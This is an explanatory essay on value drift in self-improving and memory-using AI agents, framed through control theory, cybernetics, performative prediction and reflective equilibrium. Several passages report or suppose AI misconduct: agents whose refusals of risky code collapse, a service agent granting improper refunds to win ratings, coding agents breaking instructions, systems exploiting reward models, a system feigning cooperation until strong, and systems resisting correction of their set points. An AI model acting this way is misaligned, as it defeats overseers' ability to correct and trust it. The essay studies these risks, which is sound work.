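To test the effect of changing a model's parameters, the researchers used models from Absolute Zero, the self-play system by Zhao and colleagues that checks answers by running code. All of the models did worse on safety tests after this training, and the decline was gradual in the two that the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. Running code is a good external check on whether programs are correct, but it doesn't test whether a model should refuse to write malicious ones, so nothing in the training loop kept the models refusing. Several of the models started as base models, which usually have little training in refusing requests, so a finished chatbot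 might behave differently.

Memory had a larger effect. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote notes on strategies from its experience. It refused 99.4% of requests for risky code before it had these notes and 54.4% with them in its input. Its parameters hadn't changed, so deleting the notes should restore its refusals.

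The experiment compared these notes with no notes, so it doesn't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals. A large amount of text about programming might have had the same effect. The researchers could test this with irrelevant notes of the same length. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

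Memory can also change an agent's conduct suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety was stable for 50 rounds. Then the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A test every few hundred rounds could easily miss the start of such a change.

An automatic search for a workflow that solved more programming exercises did similar damage. It selected a workflow that generated three answers and combined them, and the refusal rate for risky requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favor more detailed answers, which are often better for ordinary exercises but can be more dangerous when the request is harmful.

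The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift because the tests didn't compare the agents with an earlier, safer version of themselves. The agents still showed serious weaknesses. Those that made a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Even the best of six models rejected only 7.28% of downloaded programs with hidden malicious code.

The change was much smaller in a longer experiment. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an agent built on Qwen3-32B learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps. The success rate of attacks in a separate safety test rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The paper argues that the rise wasn't due to chance, because the rate never returned to its starting level. This is weak evidence because successive versions of the agent share most of their memory, so a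 chance change could persist.

### Must an isolated society of agents become unsafe?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim that some drift is unavoidable. According to their "trilemma", a society of agents can't combine continuous self-improvement, complete isolation and unchanging safety. They represent human safety standards as an ideal probability distribution over texts, π\*, and measure a society's departure from it by KL divergence. A society is isolated if its next state depends only on its present state, with no new information about π\*. It follows that

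*I*(π\*; next state) ≤ *I*(π\*; present state)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Someone who hears about an event only from a witness can't learn more about it than the witness knew.

The formula uses "less than or equal to", so mutual information can stay the same or shrink, but it can't grow. Agents that learned new mathematics while keeping their safety rules in a file they couldn't edit might lose none of this information. Mutual information also doesn't measure good conduct, because a society that did the exact opposite of every rule would reveal the rules perfectly.

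To argue that safety must decline, Wang and colleagues also assume that each agent learns only from a new, finite sample of the society's own output, so nothing maintains safe behavior that the sample happens to leave out. This is the same as the pure loop that discards all earlier data, except that safe behavior is lost instead of rare words. An agent that kept its original safety examples and trained on them every round wouldn't meet this assumption.

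Some of the researchers' evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They describe agents there that agreed on falsehoods, gradually abandoned safety rules and fell into repetitive exchanges. But Moltbook is open, so it doesn't test what happens in isolation. They also report declining safety in two closed systems, which fits their theory but can't show that safety must decline in every closed system.

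The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reasonably treats the trilemma as a constraint on design rather than a universal law. A society that loses information about human standards can't reliably recover it without access to a source that still has it. A developer can avoid that situation by keeping a copy of the standards or an outside test.

A group can also cause harm even when each member rarely does. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment doesn't generally carry over from individual agents to societies, partly because rare failures add up. If a million agents each do one task a day and fail dangerously once in 100,000 tasks, they will produce about ten dangerous failures a day even without drift. The paper concludes that safety requires continuous observation, which would also help detect drift.

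### Loops that are meant to correct values

Some developers use self-training to improve a model's conduct. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an influential early method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answered harmful requests, then criticized and revised its answers using written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers using such principles, and its choices provided a reward for reinforcement learning.

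The principles came from people and stayed the same during training, so the model wasn't judging its output purely by its own standards. But a model still had to interpret the principles. If it gradually came to believe that honesty allows kind falsehoods, it could approve more of them while still citing the principle of honesty. Anthropic therefore needed an outside test, and had people compare the finished models' answers.

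Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Because Anthropic trains Claude on the document, it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. For example, suppose that a constitution is equally likely to be good or bad, and that training leads a model to endorse 95% of good ones and 90% of bad ones. Endorsement then raises the probability that the constitution is good only from 50% to 51%. Disagreement is stronger evidence, since it raises the probability that the constitution is bad to 67%.

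AI agents can also search for new ways to correct a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents designed training methods and data to reduce ten failures, such as deception. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark, longer conversations and models up to 4.7 times as large.

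Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. But the researchers' methods were one-shot, so part of the agents' advantage may have come from being able to try more ideas. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't improve their results.

The outside test here is a set of benchmarks for known failures. An agent can try many methods because each one gets a score, but it has no score to guide it on failures that nobody has learned to measure. The held-out benchmark is useful evidence that the agents didn't simply learn to pass particular tests, but it also measures a kind of failure people had already identified.

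*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a chain of AI systems, each helping to align the next, could fail even if none of them sabotages the work. Many important questions in alignment research have no clear-cut answer and are hard for people to check, so the research could look convincing but contain a serious error. If each step independently had a 5% chance of introducing an undetected error, ten steps would have about a 40% chance of introducing at least one. Systems with the same blind spot could also miss the same error, so adding more of them as reviewers might not help much.

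### The loop through users

Value drift can also involve the people who use a model. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues propose that models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn the reinforced beliefs from later data. This loop could reduce the variety of people's beliefs and make false ones permanent.

Suppose in every round, each person moves 10% of the way towards a shared model's opinion, and the next model learns the average of everyone's opinions. The average stays the same, but differences between people shrink by 10% per round, so only 12% of the original spread is left after 20 rounds. Any error in the starting average remains, because the loop gain for that error is 1.

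If each person also moves 10% of the way towards their own evidence, which is correct on average, the shared error shrinks by 10% per round. The differences between people settle at half the size of the differences in their evidence. Independent evidence therefore has the same effect on people as new outside data has on a model.

Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis using simulations in which language models stood in for people, and records of real conversations with GPT models. In the real conversations, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The simulations show that the loop can work as proposed, but simulated users may be much easier to influence than real ones.

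The records are more realistic but harder to interpret. A new version can attract different users or lead people to use the product for different tasks, and either could reduce diversity without changing anyone's beliefs. In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to different models and ask about their beliefs before and after. This would cover only half of the loop unless the researchers also trained a new model on the resulting conversations.

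### Should we expect capable systems to drift?

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, presents a general argument that an AI system's values can drift. Developers modify a system many times and keep the versions that appear aligned on their tests. If the tests are unreliable, the system can move away from its original values undetected.

A random walk gives a rough idea of how far an untested value could drift. If each of 100 modifications moves the value by one unit in a random direction, it typically ends up about ten units from where it began. If the tests consistently favor changes in one direction, as high ratings favored refunds, it could move 100 units. The tests may keep the loop gain below 1 for the behavior they measure, but they don't correct drift in other behavior.

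Some evidence suggests that models' values are fairly stable during use. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people whose values came from the World Values Survey. By the paper's strict measure, the values of 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's drifted over a series of conversations. But the experiment didn't retrain the models, so it can't show whether their values would survive changes to their parameters.

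Pressure can cause larger changes. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke their instructions when their surroundings contained appeals to a conflicting, safety-related value such as security. GPT-5 mini moved most strongly towards such values, which may mean that the values it learned in training persisted even as it drifted from its instructions. Grok Code Fast 1, however, drifted away from privacy.

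The strongest objection to the case for drift is that a capable, well-aligned system could help prevent it. Such a system would try to preserve its values in its successors, and might notice changes that a fixed benchmark misses. It could examine the training data, question the new model and warn the developers. The random walk treats the system as passive, but if the system can intervene in these ways, greater capability would make drift easier to correct.

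This reply depends on the first system being well aligned and on what it uses as a standard. If each version compares its successor only with itself, a long series of small changes can pass every check, as happened when Wyllie and colleagues compared classifiers with their predecessors. Comparing every version with the original model would catch such changes, but it would also preserve any mistakes in the original's values. A system determined to protect those values might resist developers' attempts to correct them.

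According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, researchers don't yet know how often agents drift without an attacker. To find out, the survey recommends giving agents only harmless material, testing them repeatedly with the same safety questions, and recording which changes they accepted, which they rejected and which were never available to them. Without those records, researchers could see that an agent had become less safe but couldn't tell whether the way it chose changes was the cause.

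## Is a stable loop an ethical one?

A test that found no value drift would show that a system had kept its values, but not that they were good. The proposal that ethics is a kind of feedback stability therefore needs a reason to think that a stable loop preserves values worth keeping. Cybernetics offers better reasons than the forum posts on recursive alignment.

### What the cyberneticians claimed

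Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and his colleagues Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that purposeful behavior requires negative feedback. A cat chasing a mouse, for example, keeps comparing its position with the mouse's and correcting its path. On this view a machine can have a purpose too, since a purpose is whatever the corrections are directed toward.

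The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described what the corrections protect, which he called "essential variables". *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* (Sarosiek, 2024) explains that these are the quantities critical to a system's functioning, like body temperature and blood pressure in a mammal. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby described a machine called the homeostat. When a disturbance pushed an essential variable out of bounds, the homeostat switched to new settings at random until it found some that brought the variable back. Ashby called this ability ultrastability. It combines a fast loop that corrects deviations with a slow loop that replaces the method of correction when it fails.

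Stability in Ashby's version concerns the essential variables. If these include whether people get the help they need, the chatbot that refuses every request fails badly, even though its refusals never vary. Good control often requires output that changes a lot, as when a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the heater on and off all day.

Ashby's law of requisite variety quantifies this. Suppose a controller faces 12 kinds of disturbance, and any two of them lead to different outcomes if the controller meets them with the same response. With three responses, it can't reduce the 12 disturbances to fewer than 12/3 = 4 outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, it needs 12 responses. A chatbot with one reply for everything can't control anything except its own output, so model collapse is a failure under this version of the proposal.

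An animal's essential variables are those, such as temperature, that must stay within a safe range for it to survive. A chatbot has no such natural limits, so its developers have to choose which variables are essential and what their limits are. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio extends homeostasis to ethics. In Sarosiek's summary, he traces social norms and morality to the need for physical and psychological balance, and compassion can be understood as a way for a community to support its members. This may be good history, but it doesn't establish which norms are right, because a community can also keep its balance by driving out everyone who complains.

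Heinz von Foerster, who extended cybernetics to the people who study systems, proposed a direction instead of a set point: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Pangaro, who gives this as the exact wording in *Invitation to Recursioning*, adds that von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggested many arbitrary variants. Von Foerster was wary of preaching. In his 1990 Paris lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, he said that he would never have dared to propose such an outrageous title himself. He later told the interviewer Bernhard Poerksen that he should have addressed the rule to himself, beginning it with "Heinz".

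### Steering instead of aiming

*Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, a forum post, criticizes on engineering grounds the assumption that developers must give an AI system exactly the right values before it begins recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which it repeatedly improves itself. The post compares this to aiming a rocket at Mars and never steering. Over a straight flight of 225 million kilometers, a one-degree error would make the rocket miss by about 3.9 million kilometers, nearly 600 times the planet's width. Real spacecraft correct their course, and if each correction removes 90% of the remaining error, four corrections cut the miss to about 400 kilometers.

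To steer an AI system in this way, developers need sensors that detect misalignment. The post suggests behavioral tests, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a model. Developers also need actuators, which are ways to change the system, such as further training or direct edits to its parameters. An actuator can be crude as long as it moves the system in the right direction. If it moves the system in the wrong direction, more feedback makes the misalignment worse. Both sensors and actuators have to cover most of the ways values can drift.

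Delay can make even an accurate controller fail. Suppose the controller subtracts the whole measured deviation each round. With an up-to-date measurement, the deviation is gone after one round. If the measurement is one round old, the deviation runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and repeats. If it is two rounds old, the deviation runs 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 and continues in ever-larger swings. A controller that subtracts only a fifth of the measured deviation is stable even with measurements five rounds old. Corrections should therefore be small when tests are slow, although a developer who discovers a problem late will probably want to make a drastic one.

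The post's remedy for delay is to pause the system after each round of improvement until the tests are finished, which nobody can do with a rocket. Pausing is a good idea if developers are willing to wait and the system doesn't resist.

Several commenters doubted that control theory tells us much about self-improvement. One wrote that rocket engineers know the relevant physics, but nobody knows how values change when a system improves itself. The post had already argued that simple controllers often work on complicated systems, as thermostats do, because deviations behave simply near the fixed point. That is true of small, gradual changes, but another commenter pointed out that self-improvement comes in finite steps, where a small change could have large effects, and that a system may cross a threshold and suddenly gain a new ability. Success at controlling one version would then be poor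 evidence that the next version can be controlled.

### Enough, rather than as much as possible

A controller also needs a target, and Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that targets should have upper limits. Many arguments about dangerous AI imagine a system that maximizes one quantity forever, such as the number of paperclips in the world. Animals have several needs, each with a range that is good enough, and too much can be as harmful as too little. One simple way to give an AI system goals of this kind is to penalize the squared distance from each set point:

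score = −[*w*₁(*x*₁ − *s*₁)² + *w*₂(*x*₂ − *s*₂)² + …]

Here *x* is the present level of something the system needs or should provide, *s* is its set point and *w* is its importance. Suppose food and drink each have a set point of 2 and a weight of 1. An agent that adds up quantities would rate 4 units of food and no drink as highly as 2 of each. Under the penalty, the balanced diet scores 0 and the unbalanced one −8. A system with a set point of 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop.

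Pihlakas also expects such a system to accept correction, because once its needs are met it has no strong reason to stop people from giving it new ones. The formula alone is not enough to support this argument.

 

A system that evaluates the future by its present set points has an incentive to resist changes to them. If its temperature set point is 20 and it predicts that people will raise the set point to 25, the change carries a penalty of 5² = 25 by its present standard. Pihlakas assumes a design that allows set points to change, and says that the details of making a system neither resist such changes nor cause them still need work.

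A system with a limited goal can still put unlimited effort into it. It could use enormous resources to make sure it had exactly 100 paperclips. Pihlakas considers a similar case, in which a safety rule is so strict that the system uses the whole universe to check that it has obeyed, and answers that safety checks also need diminishing returns.

The choice of what the formula measures is a hidden ethical choice. If a group of ten people is 10 units short of what it needs, the penalty on the group's total shortfall is 10² = 100. If the penalty is instead calculated for each person, who is 1 unit short, the ten penalties add up to only 10. Pihlakas warns about this kind of error, in which a large disadvantage to a whole gender is counted as many small disadvantages to individuals.

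The post offers arguments rather than experiments with AI. Its practical example is workforce-planning software that Pihlakas built on these principles and says has worked successfully over 15 years. This is encouraging evidence that the formula can balance competing goals, but scheduling software has little opportunity to interfere with its own targets.

### The best choice can be unstable

Even a loop with perfect measurements can settle in the wrong place. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that change the outcomes they predict. A small example shows what can happen. Suppose a town predicts the demand for buses and provides a service of matching size, *t*. Better service attracts riders, so

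average demand = 1 + 0.25*t*

loss = *t*²/2 − *t* × demand

The first part of the loss is the cost of the service, and the second is its benefit. Each year, the town takes last year's demand as given and sets *t* equal to it, which is the best choice for that demand. Next year's *t* is therefore 1 plus 0.25 times this year's *t*. The loop gain is 0.25, so the service quickly settles at *t* = 1.33, where the loss is −0.89.

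A town that allowed for its own effect on demand would do better. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a loss of 0.25*t*² − *t*, which is lowest at *t* = 2, where it is −1. But *t* = 2 isn't a fixed point. If the town starts there, retraining its prediction every year moves *t* away from the best choice, to 1.5, then 1.375, then 1.34, and the loss rises each time.

Perdomo and colleagues call the first point performatively stable and the second performatively optimal. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that a stable point can never have a lower expected loss than the optimum. This is true by definition, since the optimum is the model with the lowest expected loss once its own influence is counted.

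Sometimes no stable point exists. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and every prediction is wrong. The best choice is to keep the prediction at one half.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which retraining does settle. Each round multiplies the distance between two models by at most

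*εβ*/*γ*

where *ε* measures how strongly the data respond to the model, *β* measures how sharply the loss's slope can change, and *γ* measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. In the bus example, *ε* is 0.25 and the other two are 1, so the formula gives the loop gain of 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable points can be useful. They prove that the distance between a stable point and an optimum is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* measures how strongly the loss depends on the data. If the bus service can range from 0 to 2, *L* is 2 and the limit is 1, compared with an actual distance of 0.67. When predictions have little influence, the stable point must therefore be close to the optimum. This is more reassuring for a weather forecast than for a system that influences what millions of people believe or buy.

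The optimum isn't necessarily more ethical than the stable point, because "optimal" only means that the loss is low. Another of their examples shows this if we read it as a lending model. Suppose there are two equally large groups of borrowers, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other would default if the lender treated everyone alike. Predictions influence defaults, perhaps through interest rates:

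predicted default rates = 0.5 ± *θ*

actual default rates = 0.5 ± (0.1 + 0.3*θ*)

The stable model has *θ* = 0.143. It predicts default rates of 64.3% and 35.7%, and both predictions come true. The optimal model has *θ* = 0.25. It predicts 75% and 25%, but the actual rates are 67.5% and 32.5%. Its squared error is slightly lower (0.225 versus 0.230) because extreme outcomes are easier to predict. But it exaggerates the difference between the groups and increases the actual gap from 29 to 35 percentage points. Most people would probably prefer the stable model, since its predictions at least match the actual default rates.

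Neither model's loss measures how the borrowers fare. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, observes that performative prediction relies on assumptions about how smoothly the data respond, instead of focusing on people's utility functions. This makes the mathematics more general, but anyone who wants the loop to serve the borrowers has to add the borrowers' interests to the loss.

### Patrols that create their own evidence

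Predictive policing uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it as an urn of red and black balls, with each color representing the recorded crimes in one of two areas. Each day, the color of a randomly drawn ball decides which area the only officer visits. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

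If both areas have the same crime rate, no one can learn this from the records. Each area's share of patrols settles at a level that depends on the initial records and chance. With one initial record for each area, every split is equally likely. In the researchers' data, the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their crime rates were equal, the first would still end up with about 62% of the patrols.

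A slight difference in crime rates leads to a much larger difference in patrols. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and another has a rate of 11%, the second eventually gets all the patrols. This outcome is stable because a few patrols sent to the first area would find too little crime to change the pattern.

Crimes that residents report enter the records wherever the officer goes, so they provide some outside data. They reduce the error but don't remove it. Based on estimates of drug use, 56.7% of patrols should go to the first of the two Oakland areas. With discovered and reported crimes weighted equally, the researchers' formula gives about 60%. When the researchers compared the first area with a randomly chosen one, the correct share was 61%, and the formula gives about 66%.

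The correction is to drop some of the discovered crimes from the records. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally to the records, because 0.9 × 0.1 is the same as 0.1 × 0.9. In simulations, the corrected urns converged to the true crime rates. The researchers also corrected the input to PredPol, a commercial predictive policing program, and its predictions then fluctuated around the right ratio.

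This works because the researchers know how patrols produce records, which the records themselves don't show. Their correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers search people more often in one area, the correction doesn't remove the resulting bias. Ensign and colleagues also assume that an area with a given share of the crime should get the same share of the police. Someone who thinks frequent patrols harm a neighborhood could reject that goal, and the corrected loop would still move patrols toward it just as steadily.

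Corrections can also fail because automated decisions change the population they apply to. Pagan and colleagues note that measures to make these decisions fairer often work in the short term but do worse after several rounds, and can widen the gap between groups. People who design such measures tend to assume that the population stays the same.

### Where the target and the measurements come from

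In a 1960 article on automation, Wiener warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want. Better feedback makes a machine better at reaching its target, which makes a bad target more dangerous.

A commenter on the control-theory post made a similar objection about today's AI. The commenter wrote that we have only a vague idea of the set point and no reliable way to tell how close a model is to it. If we had a clear set point and a reliable measure, we could simply train the model until it got there. Control theory supplies neither, because "controllers are only as good as the feedback you send them".

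The best answer is that rough targets and frequent correction can be enough. Parents raise children without a definition of a good life, and courts improve the law one case at a time. People can often tell that a particular answer is cruel without being able to define cruelty. Their judgments don't have to be very accurate, either. If each measurement has a random error and the controller removes a fifth of the measured deviation each round, the errors partly cancel, and the system's deviation settles at about a third the size of a typical measurement error.

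Frequent correction makes up for random errors in judgment but not for consistent bias. If the errors all point the same way, a controller will hold the system at the wrong level however often it measures, like a thermostat with a faulty sensor. If judges consistently mistake flattery for helpfulness, a thousand corrections will produce a more flattering model than ten.

Training can also create bias in a sensor that used to be accurate. *On Internal Alignment Architecture and Recursive Closure* argues that when a system plans far ahead, the reward model, which scores its answers in place of people, becomes something it can exploit. The system may learn to raise this sensor's readings without behaving any better.

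Another commenter described a case in which the sensor detects nothing from the start. The first system already has bad goals, but it cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to succeed on its own. The tests would show no deviation, so the controller would have nothing to correct until it was too late. The commenter said that many pessimists about AI fear this rather than the growth of small errors, but personally considered it unlikely. Still, the scenario shows why a long record of good test results can't establish that a system has good goals unless the tests can distinguish real cooperation from strategic cooperation.

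People have blind sensors too. In a 1973 lecture, *On Constructing a Reality*, von Foerster described a small area of each eye that has no light receptors. We don't notice the gap, even as a dark patch. He also described patients who had lost much of their vision to brain injuries without realizing it. Weeks later they had trouble controlling their arms or legs, and only clinical tests showed that the cause was visual. They recovered control after wearing a blindfold for one or two months, which made them rely on their sense of posture instead.

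In this case a second sense made up for the failure of the first. An AI system likewise needs some checks that don't share its main test's weaknesses, such as interviews with people it has affected to supplement ratings from people who liked its answers. Another of von Foerster's examples suggests why one sensor shouldn't be the final authority. When people listened to a recording of a single word on a loop, they began to hear other words after 50 to 150 repetitions, even though the recording never changed. About 200 listeners to "cogitate" reported 758 alternatives, including "cut the steak".

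### Can a loop learn that its target was wrong?

A loop that returns to its target after every disturbance also reverses moral improvements, because it corrects any deviation from the target. Suppose an assistant's instructions contain an unjust rule, and a user persuades the assistant to make a justified exception. If the next round of training restores the rule, the loop has worked as intended.

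Organizations face the same problem. *Reflections on recursion and the evolution of learning* draws on Gregory Bateson's levels of learning and on the "double-loop learning" of Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, people change what they do to reach a goal, while in double-loop learning they also question the goal. A hospital might first try to shorten waiting times, then ask whether this focus is making doctors rush.

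The second loop in Ashby's homeostat changes the settings but not the essential variables. A loop that revised the essential variables would need some standard for doing so, and that standard could also be wrong. Any further loop added to correct that standard would have the same problem.

Reflective equilibrium is a method in ethics that is meant to avoid this regress. John Rawls named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). You start with general principles and judgments about particular cases, and where they conflict, you revise whichever seems less convincing. For example, someone may believe that people must always keep their promises, but also that you should miss a lunch appointment to save a drowning stranger. The judgment about the stranger is more convincing, so the principle has to allow exceptions. In another case, the principle might be more convincing, and you would revise the judgment.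 No belief is a permanent set point, and the process stops when the judgments and principles fit together.

That stopping point is still a fixed point, and stability doesn't make it ethical. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a forum post about AI systems that extrapolate human values, points out that a moral view judged only by its own consistency can end up "self-referentially stable, but not nice". Many such end points exist, and consistency alone doesn't favor the good ones.

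The post adds that mistakes tend to end the process too soon. Someone who values both individual freedom and the preservation of cultures has to reconcile them again and again. Dropping one makes life much easier, and a dropped value rarely returns, much as a word that vanishes from a pure self-training loop can't come back. If each conflict carries a 2% chance of permanently losing a value, the chance of losing it within 50 conflicts is 64%.

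Philosophers have long criticized reflective equilibrium on similar grounds. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making beliefs fit together gives them no credibility if they had none to begin with. Suppose a landlord thinks that members of some minority don't pay their rent. His principle is that landlords should choose reliable tenants, and he judges that he was right to turn away each applicant from the minority. His principle and judgments fit together perfectly.

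Norman Daniels and other defenders of the method reply that it should be wide, meaning that a person has to consider rival moral theories and relevant facts as well as his own judgments and principles. The landlord would then have to look at who actually pays rent. This is a good reply, because much prejudice depends on false beliefs. But if every landlord in town shares the prejudice, no member of the minority has a rental record there, just as a police department has few records of crime in an area it doesn't patrol. Someone has to collect the missing evidence to reach a wide equilibrium, and it may have to come from the people the prejudice excludes.

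Facts won't persuade a landlord who knows that the minority pays reliably and dislikes them anyway. Defenders of reflective equilibrium can answer that no method leads everyone to the truth from every starting point, and that science also begins with observations that may be mistaken. But the comparison with science is limited, because two laboratories can measure the same metal to find which instrument is faulty, while two people with opposite moral convictions may have no equivalent test. People can therefore use reflective equilibrium to discover that a target was wrong, provided that something else they believe, or can be brought to believe, counts against it.

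The forum post suggests that developers could safeguard an AI by specifying the right values in advance, keeping the system close to its starting point, or identifying the features of bad end points and avoiding them. Keeping it close to its starting point would also preserve any prejudices it had there. One commenter proposed that a moral view shouldn't be allowed to get simpler as it gets more consistent, which would prevent it from becoming consistent just by dropping a value. Another replied that someone with a separate set of moral rules for each race would have a simpler and obviously better view if they replaced them with a single set for everyone.

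Other commenters questioned whether values should converge at all. One argued that human values have always changed with circumstances, so perhaps we should ask what kind of process we want instead of what final state. The question about process suits a feedback loop better, because developers can check whether the people affected can object and whether a change can be undone without knowing where the process will end. It also makes the ethical question harder to avoid, because somebody has to decide who gets to object and how much their objections count.

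### Is variety good in itself?

Nobody should regret the variety lost when a society gives up separate moral rules for each race, so von Foerster's imperative can't mean that every additional choice is an improvement. Simply counting choices would give equal weight to a shop stocking a twentieth brand of bottled water and a law letting workers leave an employer without losing their homes. Pangaro's remark about arbitrary variants suggests that von Foerster didn't intend such a count, but then someone has to judge which choices matter.

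Giving one person more choices can also leave another with fewer. A chatbot that explains how to secretly track someone's phone gives a stalker a new choice and may leave the victim afraid to go out. *Undeciding the decidable* argues that von Foerster's approach is of limited help where there is conflict, inequality or a need for collective action. Fishing is a standard example of the need for collective action. If every crew can catch as much as it likes, the fish may run out, so a catch limit that removes a choice today preserves many later.

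In von Foerster's defense, he offered a personal maxim. *Undeciding the decidable* explains that he distinguished decidable questions from undecidable ones and asked people to take responsibility for their answers to the latter. Arithmetic settles whether 14 is even, so nobody has to take responsibility for the answer. But a person who claims only to be following the rules when deciding how to treat a dying friend is avoiding responsibility, because no procedure settles that question. The paper accepts this as a useful criticism of moralism. But a maxim that helps one person reflect on a decision gives little guidance to developers whose system must treat millions of people with conflicting interests.

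Variety is more clearly useful for finding errors. If ten reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a mistake, at least one will notice it 97% of the time. If all ten have the same blind spots, the chance that any of them notices it may be no better than 30%. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby observed that giving a set of machines the same input tends to reduce the variety among them. Developers who train all their monitoring systems on the same examples of bad behavior may therefore lose the variety they need to catch unfamiliar kinds of bad behavior.

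If no errors remained to find, though, universal agreement that slavery is wrong would be no loss. But questions such as how to mourn a parent or what music to write have many good answers, and people have reason to want to choose their own. A model could suggest the same funeral to everyone without making an error, and each family might even be satisfied. People would still lose something if they came to rely on its advice and their own ways of mourning disappeared. The range of the model's suggestions matters here because it helps people keep a range of their own.
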